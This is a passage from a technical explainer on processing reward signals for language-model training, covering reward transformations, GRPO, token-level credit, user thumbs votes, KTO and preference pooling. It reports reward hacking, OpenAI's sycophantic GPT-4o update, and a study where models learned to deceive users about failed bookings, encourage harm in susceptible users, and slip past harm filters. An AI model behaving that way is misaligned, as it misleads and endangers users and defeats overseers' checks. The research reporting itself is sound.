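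Unlike the log-sigmoid, the sigmoid also levels off at the bottom. PAR gives almost 0 to an answer 8 points below the reference and 0.02 to one 4 points below, so it barely rewards a model for improving a very bad answer to a less bad one.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples. They tested each model after one pass through the data. The win rate below is how often a language model judge preferred its answers to the starting model's, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that the judge marks out of 10:

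| What happened to the score | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, for comparison | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Nothing | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Centred and divided by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (min-max) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
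| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The first three methods ended in reward hacking, meaning the model raised its score without improving its answers. A model trained on raw scores was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices. Another model answered a request for presentation slides with technical-sounding nonsense.

Clipping probably failed because its limits depended on the running mean, so they rose as the model learned to score higher. Fixed ceilings did reduce reward hacking in a separate test, as did raising β, the weight of the drift penalty, from 0.01 to 0.1. The standard setting in these experiments was only 0.005, so the raw scores might have done much better in the table with a stronger penalty.

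The min-max result supports the same conclusion. With a fixed minimum and maximum, min-max rescaling is linear, so it only changes the relative strength of the drift penalty. If scores had ranged over 20 points, it would have the same effect as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1. It came close to PAR without any curve, which suggests that much of PAR's advantage after one pass came from making the rewards smaller. After a second pass, the win rates of min-max and WARM had fallen while PAR's had stayed high, so the curve may matter more in long training. The weak penalty could also explain why the log-sigmoid did worse here than in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who compared models across many values of β.

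Centring was also essential for PAR, as applying the sigmoid to the raw score did much worse. Centring with one reference answer worked about as well as with ten.

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw scores on four models and a different dataset. With PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking on three of the models, including Gemma2-9B, whose win rate fell to zero. PAR remained stable on all three, and neither method failed on the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base. PAR made little difference to the best checkpoint of a run, so a designer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from it. Its main benefit is that the designer can stop training over a longer period and still get a good model.

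### Combining scores for different qualities

A chatbot should be helpful and harmless, and designers often train a reward model for each quality and add the scores. An excellent score for one can then offset a bad score for the other. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and a second would beat it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw scores add to the same total. If designers apply the log-sigmoid to each score before adding, the totals are the logarithms of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.99 × 0.45 ≈ 0.45, so the first answer scores clearly higher. If the two judgements are independent, the product is the chance that the answer beats the reference on both qualities.

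Wang and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid sum with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. The log-sigmoid sum produced more answers that improved on the starting model in both respects. It also did so when they skipped training and only picked the best of up to 191 answers from the model. This left little room for reward hacking, so the gain there probably came from how the scores were combined.

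Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to someone with plenty. It has an adjustable threshold, penalty and curvature. With the settings that did best in validation, it turns a score r into

ln(r + 1) if r is above 0

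2r if r is 0 or below

The transformation was applied only to the harmlessness score. An answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has a raw total of 2, and one that scores 1 and 0.5 has a raw total of 1.5. After the transformation, the totals are 0 and about 1.4, so the safer answer scores higher.

A larger Gemma model compared answers from Gemma 2B trained with and without the transformation. Excluding ties, it preferred the model trained with the transformation in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. With each tie counted as half a win, the harmlessness figure was 61%, so more than half of those comparisons must have been ties.

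Replacing the logarithm with a straight line had little effect, making the model slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. Removing the double penalty for negative scores made the model much less helpful, because it often avoided answering. This is surprising, since a weaker penalty for harm should make a model less likely to avoid a question. The model trained on untransformed scores used an equally weighted sum, so some of the transformation's gain may have come from giving harmlessness more weight.

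### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO's normalization of rewards within each group cancels any shift or stretch the designer applied earlier, and it can partly undo a nonlinear transformation. If three answers score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, their PAR rewards differ by less than 0.006. After normalization, the best and worst are about 2.4 apart, almost as far as they would have been without PAR. This may be one reason PAR helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that PAR helps mainly by stabilizing the critic, and GRPO has no critic.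 With GRPO on Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training on raw scores ended slightly ahead, at 84% compared with 81% for PAR.

Liu and colleagues object that the division gives questions different weights depending on their difficulty. Take eight answers to a question, each worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

| Right / wrong | Standard deviation | Advantages with division (right, wrong) | Advantages without division (right, wrong) |
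|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| 7 / 1 | 0.33 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 |

Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages on the evenly split question and triples them on the easy one. It also triples them on a question with one right answer and seven wrong ones. Algorithms often divide by a standard deviation taken over a whole batch of questions, which scales every question's advantages by the same factor. GRPO instead uses each question's own standard deviation, so the factor varies between questions.

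The division increases the easy question's weight relative to the even one's, but the even question still has the larger total. Ignoring signs, the eight advantages add up to 8 on the even question and 5.3 on the easy one, compared with 4 and 1.75 without the division. The easy question's total therefore rises from 44% to 66% of the even one's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and claims that GRPO gives the most weight to nearly decided questions and almost none to contested ones. That is true of the single wrong answer in the table, but not of the question as a whole.

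Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the resulting advantage equals, up to a constant factor, an answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers in the group.

A reply in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) is that the reweighting is "not an accidental side effect", because it amounts to a different learning objective. If p is the model's success rate on a question, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p. With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of

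2 · arcsin(√p)

This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising a success rate from 90% to 100% adds about 3.2 times as much to the objective as raising one from 50% to 60%. Both objectives are highest when the model solves everything, but they can rank imperfect models differently. A model that solves each of two questions 60% of the time has a higher average success rate than one that solves one question every time and the other 15% of the time, but GRPO's objective is higher for the second model (3.94 versus 3.54).

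Small groups limit the effect. With eight answers, the largest possible factor is the tripling in the table, since a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no update. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the average factor was 2.84 for the hardest questions and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. But the hardest questions produced a usable group only 2.1 times per run on average, compared with 5.3 times for easy ones, so how often a question produced an update mattered more than the division.

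Few tests isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues removed both this division and a second one, by answer length, in their comparison. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to state its confidence accurately. Leaving out the standard deviation raised results by 0.06 on average, but the test covered only one model, on a task quite unlike mathematics.

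### Sharing one score among tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and the original version then divides that advantage by the number of tokens. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. A longer answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token if it is wrong and weaker reinforcement per token if it is right. Liu and colleagues found a similar division in five open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. When they divided by a constant instead, as part of a revised method called Dr. GRPO, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up.

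PPO, by contrast, usually gives the whole score to the last token, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier tokens earned it. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, instead run the reward model on every prefix, meaning the answer up to a given token, and reward each token for the change:

reward for a token = score up to and including it − score just before it

A later version, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, renames the method RED and illustrates it with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The answer scores 0.8, and its first word, "Yes", receives 0.4 of that.

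As with the Playhouse utilities, the differences telescope. Here they sum to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, so without discounting the best policy stays the same. But the reward model was trained on complete answers, so its scores for fragments may be poor. Those errors cancel in the total but can still make learning less stable.

In a question-answering test with LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred RED's answers to the starting model's in 59.5% of comparisons and the starting model's in 20.5%. For ordinary PPO, the figures were 33.5% and 31.5%. With LLaMA3-8B, RED raised the reward model's average score from 3.97 to 5.63, but its lead over the starting model in GPT-4's comparisons was almost the same as PPO's. RED won 44.5% and lost 31.5%, a lead of 13 points, while PPO won 38% and lost 25.5%, a lead of 12.5 points.

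Scoring prefixes always adds words in the order they appear, which can assign credit oddly. Suppose a reward model for film reviews gives "not" a score of −1, "boring" −3 and "not boring" +2. RED gives "not" −1 and "boring" +3. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each piece of text receives the average change in score it causes across all possible orders of adding the pieces. "Not" changes the score by −1 if added first and by +5 if added after "boring", so it receives +2. "Boring" changes the score by −3 if added first and by +3 if added after "not", so it receives 0.

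Shapley values always add up to the full score, so SCAR also leaves the best policy unchanged if there is no discounting. Calculating them takes a lot of computation, because 20 pieces can form over a million combinations. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximation that needs far fewer combinations, and divide longer answers into phrases or sentences instead of tokens. To score a combination, they replace the missing pieces with blank spaces, which produces text even less like the reward model's training data than RED's prefixes.

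They tested SCAR on three tasks with five random seeds each. The table gives the reward model's average score on test prompts:

| Task | Whole score on the last token | Score spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the score evenly helped a little on two tasks and hurt on the third, so SCAR's gains depended on how it divided the score. Language model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its answers to instructions 56.3% of the time. These gains are smaller than the scores for summaries might suggest. Both SCAR and RED help a model find high-scoring answers faster, including answers that exploit any flaws in the reward model.

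In one run of each method on summaries, SCAR with phrases earned more reward than ordinary training for the same computing time. But SCAR with single tokens was slower than a method that needs less computation, which shares out the score according to the reward model's attention weights. Cao and colleagues warn that SCAR may not suit programs that check only a final answer, because they cannot score part of a solution.

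## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down from many users turned into one score

Companies usually pay people to compare answers for a reward model and give them instructions on what to look for. They can also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from a chatbot's users, who choose when to vote. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on such votes to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout.

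### What OpenAI changed and withdrew

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect what the models learn. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the April update combined a new signal from users' votes with other changes, including fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

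OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, gave a shorter explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs votes as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models. The votes may have influenced earlier versions too, and only the separate reward signal may have been new.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how an extra signal can weaken an existing one. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the vote signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the vote signal is added with a weight of 0.25, the frank answer leads by 0.925 to 0.825, but with a weight of 1, the flattering answer leads by 1.5 to 1.3. The flattering answer leads at any weight above 0.5, even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer 0.2 higher.

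The results of OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, and the people who got the new version liked it. Since OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs votes, this test had some of the same weaknesses as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

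On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It withdrew the whole update, not just the vote signal, so the return to normal behaviour doesn't show how much the votes contributed to the problem.

Outside accounts go further than OpenAI did. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI named overtraining on thumbs votes as the cause, whereas OpenAI had described the votes as one of several possible causes. A New York Times investigation, republished as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating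 user delusions*, which summarizes that investigation, adds that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway because they cared more about engagement.

Users gave feedback by choosing between answers as well as by thumbs. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

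After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The employees' account suggests that the effect of this change depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because the rate at which users came back each day was also higher for the version they had preferred in the short term.

### Two ways to count the same votes

Suppose a chatbot answers in one of two styles, and users vote as follows:

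| Per 1,000 replies | Style P | Style Q |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 30 | 12 |
| Thumbs-down | 5 | 1 |
| No vote | 965 | 987 |
| Ups minus downs | 25 | 11 |
| Share of votes that are up | 86% | 92% |

An ordinary reward model could produce either count. If a designer codes an up vote as +1, a down vote as −1 and silence as 0, and trains on every reply, the model learns to predict an average of 0.025 for P and 0.011 for Q. If the designer discards the silent replies and trains the model to predict the probability that a vote is up, it learns to predict 0.86 for P and 0.92 for Q. A chatbot trained with the first reward model would move towards P, and one trained with the second would move towards Q.

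The totals also depend on how much a thumbs-down counts. If it counts as −5, P's total is 30 − 25 = 5 and Q's is 12 − 5 = 7. The two styles tie if it counts as −4.5.

With so few votes, the shares are also unreliable. One more thumbs-down for Q would lower its share to 12 out of 14, equal to P's 30 out of 35. A company with millions of votes can largely ignore this chance variation, but more votes don't make the voters representative. P might get more votes because people like it, or because it is more emotional and prompts them to react. Silence was already ambiguous with a single trainer, and here it covers more than 96% of the replies and comes from people who may never vote.

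### Training directly on good and bad labels

A thumbs-up applies to one answer, so it doesn't provide the pairs of answers that most training methods need. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model on separate answers labelled good or bad, without a reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

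For each labelled answer, KTO measures how much training has changed its probability:

r = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

It then adjusts the model to increase these values:

good answer: w₊ · σ(β(r − z))

bad answer: w₋ · σ(β(z − r))

Here z is the reference point, w₊ and w₋ are the weights for good and bad labels, and β controls how quickly the values level off. A good answer gains value as r rises above z, and a bad one gains value as r falls below it.

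Because the curve is steepest where r equals z, KTO learns most from answers near the reference point. At β = 0.1, an answer whose r is 30 above or below z has less than a fifth of the maximum influence. This can protect the model from accidental votes, because a thumbs-up on an answer the model has learned to avoid has little effect. But a correct label that is hard to learn may also have little effect, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

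In theory, z is the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, which other methods use as a penalty for drift. Calculating it would require sampling many new answers, so KTO estimates it from the current batch. It pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with 0. This estimate is biased but takes little compute. Leaving out the reference point lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks.

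The weights matter when one label is more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that all the good labels together weigh between 1 and 1.5 times as much as all the bad ones. Styles P and Q together have 42 thumbs-ups and 6 thumbs-downs, so each thumbs-down should count between 4.7 and 7 times as much as a thumbs-up. At the start of training, r and z are both 0, so each vote's influence is proportional to its weight. The two styles are level when a thumbs-down counts 4.5 times as much as a thumbs-up, so the recommended weights would initially push the model towards Q, whereas equal weights would push it towards P.

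The recommended range comes from experiments, mostly on benchmarks where producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the bad labels more total weight. On data with equal numbers of good and bad answers, doubling w₊ lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 53.5% to 43.0%, and halving it instead lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6% to 30.5%.

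KTO performed as well as or better than direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Most of the training data came from comparisons, which the researchers split by labelling the preferred answer good and the other bad. To imitate unpaired votes, they used KTO to train a model on only one answer per prompt. It still did slightly better than a model trained with DPO on the full pairs, though the margins of error overlapped. The experiments show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but they don't test votes from users who choose when to vote.

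### What a model can learn from a few susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when some users reward harmful answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated its answers. The researchers then labelled the highest-rated conversations good and the lowest-rated ones bad, and trained the model on them with KTO.

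They first assumed that every user could be influenced to reward harmful behaviour, and tested four kinds of conversation:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Because they could not see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of it.
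- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave higher ratings if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the first kind of conversation more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. It still distinguished the groups when the backgrounds didn't say that anyone was gullible.

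Such a change is hard to notice in an average score. If the approval rate among the 2% rises from 20% to 90% and everyone else's stays the same, overall approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points. Training still favours the change, because the model gains votes from the small group without losing any elsewhere. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

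Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of protection. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, look for harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful;
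- the same question with a written set of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed;
- the general question again, but with harmful conversations labelled bad instead of removed.

The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none worked reliably. With a filter, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In conversations about harmful wishes and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to give them from borderline cases that passed.

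The researchers chose which simulated users would reward harmful answers, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. It also used 2024 models with at most 27 billion parameters. The later GPT-4o update showed with real users that sycophancy can accompany a reward based partly on votes. However, OpenAI described a general shift in behaviour, not a model that targeted a susceptible group.

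Later reports describe harm to a minority of GPT-4o's users. The Decoder reported that by February 2026 a support group had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model that month. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, quotes the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also found its harmful effects hard to contain. These cases don't establish that training on votes caused the harm.

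More recent models appear less sycophantic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier models. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. OpenAI had changed much else in these models, so the improvements are weak evidence of how best to process votes.

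### Pooling people who disagree

Even if nobody is easy to manipulate, one score has to represent people who want different things. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, A still wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. The comparisons don't show that the majority barely prefers A while the minority strongly prefers B.

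Thumbs ratings might show this, depending on how people use them. If users approve of any answer worth at least 0.5 to them, B gets a thumbs-up from everyone and A from only 60%. If they approve only of the best answer they can imagine, A wins again.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what they know or which instructions they followed. They prove that when hidden context affects the comparisons, fitting the usual Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer any score.

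The Borda count depends on which other answers people see. Suppose the designer adds answer C, which the 60% value at 0 and the 40% value at 0.5. If everyone still picks their favourite, the results are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although A still beats both of the others and nobody has changed their mind about A or B. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reject an option that wins every head-to-head contest. That helps here because B has the highest average value, but B wins only because the designer included C.

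Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This slightly improves answers for most users but could seriously harm those who need the money.

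The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. If people know how the system combines their choices, they may have a reason to misreport them. The usual fitting method ranks answers by average value if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer, but that condition fails when an answer matters far more to one group than to another.

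### How much value pooling can lose

People's choices are not perfectly reliable, and their inconsistency contains information about how strongly they feel. Suppose each person chooses between A and B according to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(value of A − value of B))

where β now measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 10, the 60% choose A only 73% of the time, because they value the two answers almost equally, while the 40% nearly always choose B. A then wins 44% of all comparisons, so B gets the higher score. At β = 20, the 60% choose A 88% of the time, and A wins 53% overall. More consistent voters therefore lead to the worse answer.

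*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this model of choice to calculate how much average value a training method can lose. It defines the method's distortion as the largest possible ratio of the best average value an allowed policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. When A wins in the example, the ratio is 0.94 / 0.6, or about 1.6.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

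(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited comparisons. The standard method's distortion is at most the square of this number if nothing limits how far the model can drift:

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the standard method, with no drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the standard method's worst-case distortion is at least about β, or twice the lowest possible. With a limit on drift, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the designer also draws the answers to compare in a correlated way rather than independently, its distortion has no upper limit. DPO has the same distortion as the standard method in this analysis.

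Gölz and colleagues show how a drift limit can cause such a large loss. Suppose nearly everyone values answer a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while a tiny minority values only b, at 1. Most comparisons include c, which nearly always beats both a and b. At β = 10, if one person in 5,000 belongs to the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does. If people rarely compare a and b directly, b therefore gets a higher score than a. This does no harm if the model can choose c. But if the starting model almost never writes c and the drift limit prevents it from learning to do so more often, training leads the model to choose b, whose average value is about 1/500 of a's.

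These are worst cases for a single prompt, not estimates of what chatbots usually lose. The example also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the starting model also writes the compared answers.

### Remedies and their costs

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion in every setting that Gölz and colleagues study, with or without a drift limit. It searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the drift limit, rather than giving each answer a score. In the example with a, b and c, it would favour a over b because most people prefer a. But when there are only two answers, it follows the majority, so it would choose A over B at β = 20. When each answer loses to another, the policy may have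 to choose among several at random.

Collecting several comparisons from each person could reveal more about who disagrees with whom. But to beat the limit in the table, a method would sometimes have to favour an answer that loses to every other answer, which most voting rules avoid.

If users gave numerical ratings, a designer could average how much they value each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard regression computes this average even with hidden context. But averaging gives more influence to people with extreme views, and anyone can gain influence by exaggerating. People also use rating scales differently, as Yu and colleagues found in ratings of a robot arm.

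Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagree or judge by different standards. The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't include which standard applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The best distributional model did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

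The improvement came from the cautious rule of scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Scoring by the bottom 1% gives a small number of dissatisfied people a near-veto, which is useful for blocking dangerous answers but less useful when people merely differ in taste. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

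A designer could also avoid pooling by personalising the chatbot, and OpenAI promised more personalisation after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Users who prefer A could then get A, and the others B. But information that lets a model suit someone's tastes may also let it exploit their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

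## How to test whether a processing choice matters

Many of the experiments above compared complete methods that differed in several ways, so any of the differences could explain a better result. To test one processing choice, a designer can reuse the feedback signals, change only that choice and retrain the agent.

### Changing one choice at a time

The test has five steps:

1. Save the feedback signals unprocessed, with the behaviour they refer to and the time of each press or vote. A file of averages no longer shows which steps got no reaction.
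2. Build versions of the system that differ in one choice.
3. Train several agents with each version, using a different random seed for each agent. The seed fixes the random parts of training, such as a network's starting values and the agent's exploratory moves. If there is a reward model, fit it again each time.
4. Score the behaviour with a measure that the learned reward did not supply, such as a program that checks whether the task is done, or new people who judge the result.
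5. Compare the differences between versions with the differences between seeds.

Knox and Stone's mountain-car test used this design with fixed reward models, and Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man test used it with fixed videos. The mountain-car test also shows why the fourth step is necessary, because the learned reward was higher for agents that never reached the top than for agents that did.

Suppose a designer tests three ways of counting silent steps, with five seeds each, and a program counts how many of 100 tasks each agent finishes. The numbers are invented:

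| Silence counts as | Tasks finished, by seed | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62, 71, 58, 74, 65 | 66 | 6.5 |
| No data | 77, 66, 81, 70, 71 | 73 | 6.0 |
| Mild approval | 88, 91, 84, 93, 89 | 89 | 3.4 |

Counting silence as mild approval clearly helps, since the worst of those five agents beats the best of the other ten. The 7-task gap between the first two rows is much less certain. Its standard error is √(6.5²/5 + 6.0²/5), or about 4, and random variation between seeds alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. With 20 seeds per version, the standard error would fall to about 2, and a gap of 7 would be convincing. A designer who had trained only one agent per version could have compared the 71 in the first row with the 66 in the second and picked the wrong version.

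If one trainer supplied all the feedback, the table shows results for just that trainer, and even 1,000 seeds would only make those results more precise. To generalise to other trainers, the designer has to repeat the test with other people's feedback and count each person, not each training run, as one observation.

A processing choice can also change more than the designer intended. For example, a new reward curve can also shrink the range of rewards, which makes a fixed drift penalty relatively stronger. This stronger penalty is probably why simple min-max rescaling did so well in Fu and colleagues' comparison. The designer can separate the two effects by adding a version with the smaller range but without the new curve, or by tuning the penalty equally carefully for every version.

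### When people have to give new feedback

Saved feedback can't show how people would have reacted to a different agent. Knox and Stone's trainers punished high-γ agents more than low-γ ones, but this adaptation was too weak to keep most agents from failing at γ = 1. Only a live experiment could have shown either result.

A test needs fresh feedback whenever the processing choice affects what people see or what they think their answers will do. This includes any choice that changes the agent while people are still judging it, and any change to the instructions or the question. Fresh feedback matters less for a choice made after the last judgement, such as how to rescale a finished reward model's scores. Even then, the new agent may behave in ways that nobody judged, and a developer who planned another round of feedback would collect different judgements from each version of the agent.

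When a test uses saved feedback, any difference between versions comes from the processing. Live feedback adds the effect of people's reactions, and this combined effect is what a designer will get in practice. A live test needs more people, because each person can train only a few agents and the versions have to be assigned to people at random.

### Simulated teachers

A program can also simulate the human teacher. The researcher gives it a known reward and a rule for turning that reward into presses, ratings or comparisons, then checks whether the learner recovers the reward or learns to behave well under it. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and the researcher can score any behaviour against the known reward, which isn't possible with real people because nobody can look up the reward they had in mind.

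The weakness of simulated feedback is that the researcher also writes the rule that produces it. If the program picks between clips using the Bradley-Terry formula and the learner is built on the same formula, the experiment shows only how well the learner works when its assumption is true. Loftin and colleagues' simulated trainers had this problem because they withheld praise and punishment exactly as the algorithm's model of trainers specified.

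Experiments are more informative when the teacher breaks the learner's assumption. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) simulated people who underestimate how often their moves go wrong, people who care too little about the future, and people who are still learning the task. The learner assumed none of these faults, so gradually increasing each one showed how much it distorted the inferred reward. A designer could test ways of interpreting a teacher's silence similarly, by pairing each with each kind of simulated teacher. This would show which mistakes do the most harm, but finding out which are common requires studying real people.

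### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is known, researchers can compare a learned reward with it directly, without training an agent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to do so. An agent trained on a good reward may fail because of the training algorithm, and an agent trained on a bad reward may succeed by luck. For example, if a person ranks three options A, B, C, but the agent has learned to rank them A, C, B, it will still go to A. The mistake appears only when the way to A is blocked and the agent goes to C instead of B.

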